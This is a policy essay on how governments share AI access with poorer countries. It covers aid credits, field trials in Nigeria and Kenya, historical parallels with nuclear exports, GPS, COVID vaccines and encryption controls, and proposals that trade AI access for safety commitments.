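Language data is probably the best use of a small grant. The Gates Foundation spent about $2.2 million on African Next Voices, which recorded some 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages at roughly $240 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 hours of Chichewa would cost $240,000, not much more than one year of the Malawian ministry's model use. If the grant required the recipient to publish the recordings, anyone could use them to improve any model.

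For computing centres, Okolo prefers investments such as the US development finance agency's $90 million stake in Cassava Technologies, because the African company keeps ownership and builds local expertise. India goes further, using public money to rent chips to local researchers and start-ups at about 65 rupees an hour, roughly a quarter of the $3 assumed earlier for a university.

A host government can't normally order a company to give its services away. The eight companies made their 2024 pledges voluntarily, and if Amazon had never issued its credits, a Kenyan university would probably have had no legal claim to them. Okolo would like American companies to be required to export more small, high-quality open models, but forcing a company to publish a model would need a new law, which the company would probably challenge in court.

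The US government has much more say over suppliers when it is paying them. The State Department can approve the budget of its $4 million programme and hold back each stage until it is satisfied with the previous one. It could also use this power to require suppliers to hand over a clinic's data on request or test their software in the local language. Another option is to pay only for results. In November 2025 the department offered Zipline, a Californian drone company that delivers medical supplies, up to $150 million if African governments signed $400 million of contracts. Okolo doubts that heavily indebted governments can find that much.

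### What two field trials found

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that World Bank researchers ran in Edo State, Nigeria. Several hundred pupils in their first year of senior secondary school took part. Those picked by lottery practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, in two after-school sessions a week for six weeks. The others had only their normal lessons.

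The pupils with Copilot scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. On the full test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but that figure is large partly because pupils learn little in an ordinary year. The pupils with Copilot also got up to 18 more hours with a teacher and a computer, while the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't show how much the AI itself contributed.

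The pupils needed working computers, an internet connection and a room after school. Teachers were trained beforehand and guided every session. Floods, teachers' strikes and pupils' jobs kept attendance down. Pupils who came more often gained more, though they may have been keener to begin with.

The health study is much larger but less independent, because OpenAI worked on it with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. A tool built on an OpenAI model read the clinician's notes during a visit and warned of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

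Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool avoided about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt afterwards. Fewer errors ought to help patients eventually, but the tool may also have led clinicians to write fuller notes, which would make their decisions look better to the reviewers.

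Penda already had computers, electronic records and managers who measured the quality of care. A clinic with paper records could not have used the tool, even with free credits. Early on, Penda's clinicians left many of the tool's most serious warnings unresolved. Penda responded with coaching from colleagues and feedback on how each clinician was using the tool, and clinicians began to act on more of the warnings.

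In both cases someone had to supervise the work week after week. The Tech Corps is at least meant to address this problem, and it would be more useful if volunteers could also go to hospitals that had chosen other systems.

### Captive customers

Statements by American officials partly support the suspicion that AI aid is meant to create dependent customers. The official who spoke to Bloomberg wanted the Tech Corps to boost reliance on American technology. The State Department hopes that countries helped by its $4 million programme will "ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies", and it will count the deals they sign with American companies. According to the State Department, Blinken told an audience in 2024 that inclusion was "not an act of generosity" but in the interest of American firms.

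Kratsios denies that the United States wants to lock buyers in. He said of American companies and the infrastructure they sell, "They build it; it's yours". This could be true of a data centre that a government buys outright, but not of credits, since the recipient owns nothing when they run out.

The more it costs a customer to switch suppliers, the more its current supplier can raise the price. Suppose the Malawian ministry pays $200,000 a year for its model after the credits end, and would have to spend $300,000 to connect a different one, test it and retrain staff. Over three years, the supplier could raise the price by half, to $300,000 a year, before switching became cheaper. If the ministry kept its own recordings and test cases, and its software could work with several models, switching might cost $50,000, and the supplier could raise the price by only about 8%.

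A commercial motive can also help the recipient, because a company that hopes for later sales has a reason to keep its service working. The doctor in Nairobi benefits from fewer errors whoever profits. Customers also have some choice of supplier, and Okolo reports that African researchers increasingly use DeepSeek's models because they cost less than American ones. The objection is therefore strongest against aid that recipients can spend with only one supplier, and a donor could answer much of it by letting them choose.

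### More urgent spending

A harder objection is that poor countries have better uses for the money. AI aid did not cause the recent American cuts. The $33 million for AI is a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of dollars that Rubio said were spent on the cancelled USAID contracts. But a smaller budget makes every remaining dollar harder to justify, and the administration's 2027 request would cut diplomacy and aid spending by nearly another third, according to USGLC's *Proposed Cuts to Diplomacy and International Assistance Out of Step* (2026). The $4 million for AI adoption comes from a general aid account that can also pay for other things.

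Bloomberg Law reported that the closure of USAID put at risk AI systems that warn early of disease and famine. These systems can help people who have never used a computer, as long as somebody acts on the warnings.

A rough comparison supports the objection in the case of the dictation software. The Malawian ministry would spend about $4.7 million a year on the equipment loan, running costs and usage fees. If a nurse costs the ministry $3,000 a year, the same money would pay for nearly 1,600 nurses. To be worth as much, the software would have to save each of its 4,000 users almost 40% of their working time, which is very unlikely.

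If the hospitals already had computers, connections and support, the extra cost would be $200,000 for the model, plus some training. The same money would pay for 67 nurses. To match them, the software would need to save each user less than 2% of their time, or about ten minutes a day. In a country without those basics, a donor would do better to pay for electricity, connections and nurses first, since hospitals need them with or without AI.

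## Earlier cases: nuclear technology, satellite navigation and vaccines

Long before AI, governments had to decide which foreigners could use a valuable new technology. The United States shared nuclear technology in exchange for promises and inspections, and let anyone use satellite navigation for free. During the pandemic, the United States, the European Union and India each put their own people first when vaccines were scarce. The results of these choices can now be seen, but it is too early to judge most of the recent chip sales.

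### Nuclear technology

After the Second World War, American law made almost everything about nuclear energy secret and in effect banned exports. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and American officials expected it to start offering other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the officials feared that such offers would be a huge propaganda victory, especially in the developing world.

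In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and share it out for medicine, farming and electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, but it never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower described. Suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, and the agency became best known for checking what those customers did with the material. Congress had already changed the law in 1954 to allow nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The United States then trained foreign scientists, published hundreds of previously secret studies and helped other countries build small research reactors. It exported more than 25 tons of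 highly enriched uranium to 30 countries, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

#### What recipients have to accept

American companies can export reactors and fuel only to places that have a cooperation agreement with the US government, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* counts agreements with 50 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA itself. A country without nuclear weapons normally has to accept these terms, among others:

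- It lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers.
- It does not use American material or equipment for any nuclear explosive.
- It asks for American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material or passes it to another country.
- It returns the material and equipment on request if it tests a nuclear device or ends the inspections.

The inspections, called safeguards, are mostly bookkeeping. A government tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the accounts. If the accounts show 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors find 92, the government has to explain the missing 8 kilograms, about what the IAEA assumes a country needs for a first bomb.

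The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this exchange into a general rule. Countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

#### India's test in 1974

The early terms were much weaker. In 1955 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor called CIRUS. The United States supplied the heavy water, which let the reactor run on ordinary uranium instead of the enriched fuel that few countries could make. India promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked that it did.

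All reactors produce some plutonium, roughly a gram a day for each megawatt of heat. CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts, so in a year with 250 days at full power it would make:

40 megawatts × 250 days × 1 gram = 10 kilograms

This was enough for about one bomb a year, once Indian engineers had separated the plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The Nuclear Museum attributes most of the device's plutonium to CIRUS.

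India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. According to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department telegram sent on the day of the test, the United States had warned India in 1970 that it would not consider any such explosion peaceful. The two governments interpreted their agreement differently, and it gave the United States no practical way to enforce its interpretation.

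American officials had foreseen the problem. In 1955 Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that without effective controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had some plutonium. But the US government wanted to keep India out of the Soviet camp, and offered the heavy water years before the reactor was ready.

Punishment did not work well either. When Canada stopped supplying India with fuel and equipment, the Soviet Union stepped in, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The United States led other suppliers in forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export guidelines. A 1978 American law then allowed nuclear exports only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. This ended American fuel deliveries to India's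 power station at Tarapur, and France took over a few years later.

#### Whether sharing spread the bomb

Peter Lavoy's article for the Arms Control Association accepts that India, Pakistan and Israel all diverted American nuclear help to military uses. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) looked for the same pattern worldwide, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists raised the odds. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

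Miller (2017) makes the opposing case in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. A country that builds power reactors attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a secret weapons programme is easier to detect. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because most reactors run on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries operated power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type.

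His historical count supports him. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or started building power reactors without pursuing a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had already begun a nuclear energy programme, and only Argentina had a power reactor running. A government seeking a bomb may attract less attention without an energy programme. Iraq acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely undetected, partly because American analysts were watching for a power reactor.

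Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because Fuhrmann counts every kind of civil nuclear help and Miller counts only reactors that generate electricity. India's plutonium came from a research reactor that could run on uranium India mined itself, so foreign suppliers had little to withhold. They can withhold much more from a power station that needs new enriched fuel every year or two.

Fuhrmann's result may also overstate the harm. A government already thinking about a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civil help, so some of the countries in his data might have started weapons programmes anyway. The Soviet Union would probably have supplied some of them if the United States had refused. Lavoy credits the rules that grew out of Atoms for Peace with stopping diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

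Early American nuclear exports, made on loose terms, very likely helped some countries towards a bomb. The stricter terms that followed probably held others back. The United States could have asked for stricter terms in 1955, when few other countries could supply the technology.

#### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The terms are now loosening again for one buyer, Saudi Arabia, which signed a 123 agreement with the United States on 22 July 2026. The Energy Department's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the agreement as the basis for a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership".

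The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of inspection rules that 144 countries have ratified. IAEA inspectors normally visit only places with declared nuclear material. Under the protocol, they can also visit undeclared sites, uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, says the inspections that replace the protocol's cover only the sites where Saudi Arabia works with the United States. The agreement also leaves open the possibility of enriching uranium up to 20%. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did.

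The administration defends the agreement partly on commercial grounds, as it did the Gulf chip sales. Saudi Arabia had invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. Under the new agreement the two governments will draw up a list of approved suppliers, which should favour American companies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", according to AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026). Saudi Arabia would have had to accept ordinary IAEA safeguards whoever built its reactors, so the extra safeguard the United States gained is inspectors' additional access to shared sites. A Saudi programme with that access may be safer than a Russian-built one without it.

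President Trump later said the deal also depended on Saudi recognition of Israel (Davenport, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, 2026). By early December a Senate vote was approaching, and the agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted against it (ETV Bharat, *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote*, 2026).

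Softer terms for one country can also weaken the terms for others. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its own 2009 agreement, which allows it to ask for new talks if a neighbour gets a better deal.

AI is most like nuclear power when customers depend on continued supply. A supplier can stop selling reactor fuel, and a host government can cut off access to a hosted model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that a producing state can withdraw in days, as the United States did in June 2026. Inspection is harder for AI, however. An inspector can measure how much plutonium is missing from a storeroom, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Under proposals modelled on nuclear safeguards, inspectors would therefore need to count something else, most obviously chips.

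### Satellite navigation

The US Defense Department launched the first satellite of its Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1978 to guide ships, aircraft and weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then promised that civilian aircraft of every country could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. The full system was operating by 1995.

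Each GPS satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by comparing the broadcast time with the time the signal arrived, since radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second. With four satellites, the receiver can work out its latitude, longitude, height and the error in its own cheap clock.

The Defense Department worried that enemies would use the free civilian signal to aim missiles, so it made the signal less accurate under a policy called Selective Availability. It varied the satellites' clocks slightly and gave the corrections only to military users. A clock error of a ten-millionth of a second shifts a measured distance by 30 metres. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, which was accurate enough for a ship at sea but not for a driver looking for a street.

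Engineers soon got round it by using a receiver at a known location to measure the error and broadcast a correction to everyone nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, correcting errors that the Defense Department was adding. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Defense Department switched the errors off because it was short of military receivers and many American soldiers carried civilian ones.

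In May 2000, President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate adding of errors to the civilian GPS signal. Civilian accuracy improved overnight to about 20 metres or better. Clinton explained that the military could now deny GPS in a particular region when necessary, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. The United States still controls the satellites and can jam the civilian signal in a war zone while its own forces use an encrypted one. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add these errors, which made Clinton's decision harder to reverse.

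#### Why others built their own systems

Four other powers have since built navigation systems, and American control of GPS explains some of them better than others.

| System | Main motives | How much American control explains |
|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Soviet Union, then Russia) | Cold War military needs | Little beyond the rivalry itself; satellites flew from 1982, before civilians relied on GPS |
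| BeiDou (China) | Military independence, a home industry | A great deal |
| Galileo (European Union) | Civilian control, industry, independence | A good part |
| NavIC (India) | Independent coverage of India and its surroundings | Probably a lot |

Indian accounts often trace NavIC to the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, when the United States reportedly refused India precise GPS data. There is little public evidence of the refusal, but the story has influenced Indian opinion.

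The timing of Galileo suggests that Europe wanted it mainly to reduce its dependence on GPS. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, when the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal. The degradation ended in May 2000, but European transport ministers still approved development money in March 2002. European aircraft, banks and phone networks still depended on a system that the US military ran and could restrict without consulting them.

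European governments also wanted contracts for their space companies and a share of the receiver market, and might have paid for some kind of system even if they had trusted Washington completely. French politicians talked more about independence than British ones did.

American pressure then strengthened the case for independence. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers about Galileo. Its proposed signals overlapped with a new American military signal, so the United States could not have jammed Galileo without also jamming its own signal. The two sides settled the problem in 2004, when the EU agreed to move Galileo's signal.

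Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 17 years after the proposal, and has cost more than €10 billion, or over €22 for each person in the EU. Users everywhere gained from the duplication because an ordinary phone now combines several systems, which makes it more accurate between tall buildings and less dependent on any one government.

The United States never switched off GPS for Europe, but its power to do so was enough to persuade European governments to pay for a substitute. Allied governments that actually lost access to an American model in June 2026 have a stronger reason to pay for one. But somebody has to pay for each additional AI user, because every request to a model uses chips and electricity. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so another billion users cost the United States nothing, and it could offer the service to the world without choosing among them.

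### COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in 2021, and the governments that hosted the factories had to decide who would get them first. COVAX was meant to distribute them more fairly. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, ran it with the World Health Organization and CEPI, which finances vaccine research, and UNICEF handled most deliveries.

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, including about 1.3 billion donor-funded doses for 92 lower-income countries and territories. It delivered a little over 900 million, about 45% of the target. It had delivered only about 240 million by early September, so almost three-quarters of the year's doses came in the last four months.

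#### Advance purchases

In 2020 rich governments ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. They paid part of the price early, and companies used the money to build production lines and start manufacturing during the trials. In return, the buyers got the first doses.

COVAX was late to order vaccines for lower-income countries because it took until late 2020 to raise its first $2 billion for them. By then, the American government had committed more than $10 billion to vaccines for its own population, and high-income countries, with about a sixth of the world's people, had reserved more than half of the expected supply. Ordering late can mean a long wait even for a buyer with just as much money. For example, if a factory will make 100 million doses a month from January and three governments order the first 300 million in July, a buyer who orders in November gets nothing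 until April.

The early orders also increased the supply for everyone. Without them, companies would have waited for trial results before building capacity, and poorer countries would probably have got their doses even later. The harm came from who got doses first, because no large buyer set aside a share of the first months' production for other countries.

#### Production priority and export limits

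| Host | What it did | Effect on COVAX |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Gave federal vaccine orders priority over others; contracts kept early doses at home | Almost no American doses in the first half of 2021; large donations afterwards |
| European Union | Required permission for exports from late January 2021 | COVAX shipments exempt; European supply went mostly to richer buyers |
| India | Stopped large exports from late March 2021 | Lost its main supplier for eight months |

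The United States used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that makes companies fill government orders before others, rather than formally banning vaccine exports. The priority also covered filters, sterile bags and other supplies, so it could delay vaccine production abroad. In April 2021 the head of India's Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to let more raw materials leave the country.

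Meanwhile, the United States held millions of AstraZeneca doses that its own regulator had not approved. It lent about 4 million to Canada and Mexico in March. In June, Biden promised 500 million Pfizer doses to poorer countries, mostly through COVAX. By then, most American adults had received at least one dose.

The EU introduced its export permits after AstraZeneca told it to expect far fewer doses than planned. Officials approved almost every request. In the best-known refusal, in March, Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia. By October the EU had exported more than a billion doses, but less than a tenth had gone to poorer countries through COVAX. Companies were delivering to the customers that had ordered first, and this limited supply to poorer countries more than the permits did.

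India's decision did the most damage to COVAX, which had relied heavily on one company in one country. The Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, had supplied nearly all the doses COVAX had shipped by late March. Then infections in India rose steeply, to about 400,000 reported cases a day in May, and the government kept production for its own people, as most governments would have done. Deliveries from India did not resume until late November.

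Late doses were also harder to use. Donors often sent vaccines that were close to their expiry date. UNICEF reported that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses in December 2021. Some countries lacked refrigerators or staff to give injections at short notice.

Epidemiologists at Imperial College London later estimated that if every low-income country had reached COVAX's goal of vaccinating 20% of its people in 2021, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in those countries than they did. The estimate comes from a model and depends on uncertain death counts, but higher coverage would almost certainly have saved more lives.

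The shortage of AI chips could lead to the same behaviour, and American officials have already made protecting domestic supply a condition of selling the H200 to China. But unlike a vaccine dose, which can be used only once, a chip in Ohio can serve foreign users without leaving the country. When it is 2 a.m. in Ohio and few Americans are working, it is mid-morning in Nairobi, so a host government could offer the spare capacity to hospitals abroad without taking much from its own citizens.

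### Encryption software

Until 1996, American export law treated most strong encryption software as a weapon, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could usually export products with a key of only 40 bits, so Netscape, the leading web browser of the time, had a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tries a million a second would test them all in under 13 days:

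1,100,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,100,000 seconds

In 1995 a French student broke the encryption on a message from the export version of Netscape in about eight days, using idle time on the computers he had access to. Searching for the 128-bit key used in the American version would have taken him far longer than the age of the universe.

The controls could not keep the stronger software inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it was soon available abroad. The government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Supporters also printed PGP's source code as a book, because the rules covered software but not books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

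American companies complained that the export limits were losing them sales to foreign rivals without making anyone safer. Online shops also needed customers abroad to be able to send card numbers securely. The government moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996 and lifted most of the limits in January 2000. Some websites and browsers still accepted the weak export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force a connection to use them, which put American users at risk too.

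Open-weight models spread in the same way as PGP, and a ban on exporting an American one would achieve little if a foreign developer had already published a comparable model. Encryption was much easier to reproduce, however. A few programmers with a textbook could write a strong encryption program and run it on an ordinary computer, but training a new frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips. A government that controls those chips can therefore delay foreign rivals for years, even if it can do nothing about the models they have already released.

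## Proposals to trade access for commitments

The early American nuclear agreements gave countries reactors and fuel in return for a promise not to build weapons with them. Since 2023 researchers have designed similar bargains for AI, though none is in force. In most, a country gets models, chips or money and promises in return to regulate its AI developers, protect what it receives or stay out of the race to the frontier. Such bargains fit the host's geopolitical aims, one of the motives Dennis and colleagues list, but their designers also hope to make AI safer for everyone.

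### A partnership that obtains AI for its members

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Governments and companies would jointly run it and provide advanced models to countries that cannot build their own. It would pool money from member states and aid programmes, then buy access from developers or pay them to develop suitable models. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries.

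For example, people in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique speak Chichewa under different names, so the Collaborative could pay once for recordings and a tested dictation system for all three. It would still be a small customer, because ten ministries the size of Malawi's would write 100 million documents a year, which comes to only $2 million at two cents each. A host government would therefore have to encourage or pay its developers to take part.

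Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that the Collaborative could reserve its technology for countries that accept stricter AI regulation or limits on military AI. Its experts could study dangerous capabilities early and use its models to repair flaws in members' infrastructure. This defensive work now looks less speculative, because allied governments asked for Claude Mythos in 2026 for much the same reason.

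They are less confident about the development case. Poorer countries face much deeper obstacles to using AI than lack of access, and the Collaborative might help them less than other aid would for the same money.

### American benefits for safety rules

In 2024 the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition called "Chips for Peace", which the United States would probably lead. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, keep dangerous AI from spreading and share the benefits of AI with countries that accept the same rules.

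The US government could offer money, help with cyber defence, monitored access to models not sold to the public, or a say in how it tests the next generation of models. It could limit the risk by sharing only a narrow model for drug discovery or a general model one generation behind the frontier.

How much the host government must offer depends on what the other country gives up. Kenya has no frontier developer, so it would lose little by agreeing to regulate frontier development. China would be giving up a programme that its government considers vital, and access to a hosted service that the United States could switch off would be poor compensation. China would probably want model weights or a veto over some American decisions, which would require the United States to share power as well as benefits.

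If the United States makes generous offers only to governments that agree to stop their frontier AI programmes, a government without such a programme may start one in order to trade it away. The United States could avoid this by rewarding good regulation and security, which any country can provide.

### Chips for inspected countries, and a joint project for allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use the host's strongest tool, control over chips. Countries that make advanced chips and chip-making equipment would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries with adequate rules for frontier AI. A new International AI Agency would set the standards and decide which countries met them. Similarly, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.

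Chips suit this kind of bargain because a company at the frontier must keep buying new ones. A country that fell short of its commitments would lose its next shipment but could earn it back. The agreement would also improve on the country groups of the AI Diffusion Framework, because governments would know the standard in advance and the agency, rather than the US Commerce Department, would judge whether they met it. In return, the United States would have to accept the agency's judgement even about a country it distrusted.

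Belfield's second idea is a joint project to train frontier models. Allies such as Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom would contribute money, chips, engineers or electricity, and American companies would help run it. The main computing cluster would be in the United States. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contribute more get the aircraft earlier and can bid for more of the work. Allies would use the models through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country would hold copies of the weights. He expects the US government to consult its partners but make the final decisions.

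Belfield compares this project with a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. In his judgement, it ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. His argument also depends on cost. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies have since planned campuses of that size, including the one in Abu Dhabi, without such a partnership. The United States therefore needs its allies' money less than he assumed, though it still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories.

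### Oxford's framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from what poorer countries need. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The non-proliferation part makes the framework a bargain, because countries can hardly gain wider access without helping to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The paper also sets out what governments need to have in place before they can benefit.

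A companion article, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), published before the India summit, makes the ideas more concrete by recommending public AI infrastructure modelled on India's public payment system. Countries would share models, multilingual data and software connections that each could adapt for its own hospitals and schools. India's public supercomputers could host the first hub. Governments signing the summit declaration would commit to open-weight models, representative data and responsible licences. The suppliers could therefore include India and Nigeria as well as the United States and China. The article praises Nigeria's open multilingual model, N-ATLAS.

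The article also suggests patent pools, in which several owners license their inventions together on easier terms. These have lowered the price of medicines, but they may do less for AI. A drug maker licensed to use a patent can copy the medicine, but a Kenyan company licensed to use a patented training method still lacks the model's weights and the chips to train another.

The framework requires less of a host than Belfield's project does. The US government could support open releases and fund shared data without giving anyone a vote on frontier models. But its representative rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so even a declaration may be hard to get.

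### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits it makes in the future. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea at Oxford in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, especially people harmed by the technology, and recipients would promise nothing in return.

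*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the windfall clause as a middle ground between charity, which companies can stop at any time, and taxation, which may not capture enough of a monopoly's profits. A company joins voluntarily but must then keep its pledge, which applies only when its annual profits exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output.

Suppose, with invented rates, that world output is $120 trillion. The company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of that ($120 billion), 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% ($1.2 trillion), and 20% on the next part. A company with $2 trillion in profits would owe:

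(1% × $1,080 billion) + (20% × $800 billion) = $170.8 billion

That is 8.5% of its profits, or about $21 for each person in the world. A company with $150 billion in profits, which very few companies have ever earned, would owe only $300 million. The clause would therefore raise almost nothing from AI companies with profits at that level, so it cannot replace the aid that clinics need now.

Host governments would have a smaller role in this design. Their courts would enforce the pledge, and their tax authorities would decide whether companies could deduct the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that US corporate law allows companies to make such a pledge, even though the pledge would give away money shareholders might otherwise receive.

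### Checks and legal authority

| Design | Who could check compliance | Law or agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments reporting on themselves, or an international body reviewing them | A founding agreement; a treaty if members limit military AI |
| American benefits for safety rules | US officials monitoring use; inspectors for a rival's programme | Funding from Congress; a treaty for the largest promises |
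| Secure Chips Agreement | An International AI Agency | An agreement among supplier countries, and export law in each |
| Allied project | Partners working on the project, perhaps with the agency | Agreements with allies; funding from Congress |
| Oxford's framework | National regulators, with reviews after deployment | Declarations and licences; national laws on dangerous uses |
| Windfall clause | Auditors examining company accounts | A binding contract |

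Belfield proposes the most detailed checks. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could report enough sales and transfers to start a register of advanced chips, and inspectors could visit a random sample of the sites. A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which takes longer from further away. If a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server near Kuala Lumpur would arrive at least 38 milliseconds late.

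Checking a government's rules is harder than finding a chip. Ho and colleagues point to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which reviews how well countries enforce air-safety rules. Countries can refuse flights from countries that fail these reviews, and they could refuse AI products from uncertified countries in the same way. But that threat would have little effect on a country that exports no AI.

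Auditors of a windfall clause would have to check whether a company had stayed below the threshold by moving profits to an affiliate that had not signed, or by spending them on pay and new data centres.

The wording of an agreement also affects what recipients can expect. A draft AI treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have governments "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute benefits globally. It specifies no amount or date, so a poor country would struggle to prove a breach. Compliance with Belfield's chip agreement is easier to verify, because recipients would know whether they had received a licence.

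### Promises that a successor can cancel

A US president can offer access through a licence or an executive agreement without waiting for the Senate, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from some without consulting it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

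In a hypothetical deal, the United States offers a country model access worth *b* a year, and in return the country permanently gives up a military AI programme worth *c* a year. Each year, the access continues with probability *p*. The country values a benefit next year at *d* times the same benefit today.

The first year's access is worth *b*, the second year's *b* × *dp* and the third year's *b* × (*dp*)². Adding up all the years gives *b*/(1 − *dp*). The commitment never ends, so its total cost is *c*/(1 − *d*). The country gains only if:

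*b*/(1 − *dp*) ≥ *c*/(1 − *d*)

With *d* = 0.9:

| Chance that access survives each year (*p*) | Average length of access | Smallest *b* worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent | *c* |
| 0.95 | 20 years | 1.45*c* |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 2.8*c* |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 5.5*c* |

A country should refuse a commitment that costs $10 million a year in return for access worth $25 million if that access has only an 80% chance of surviving each year. At those odds, the access would have to be worth at least $28 million. If every presidential election brought an even chance of cancellation, access would have about an 84% chance of surviving each year and would have to be worth 2.4 times the cost of the commitment.

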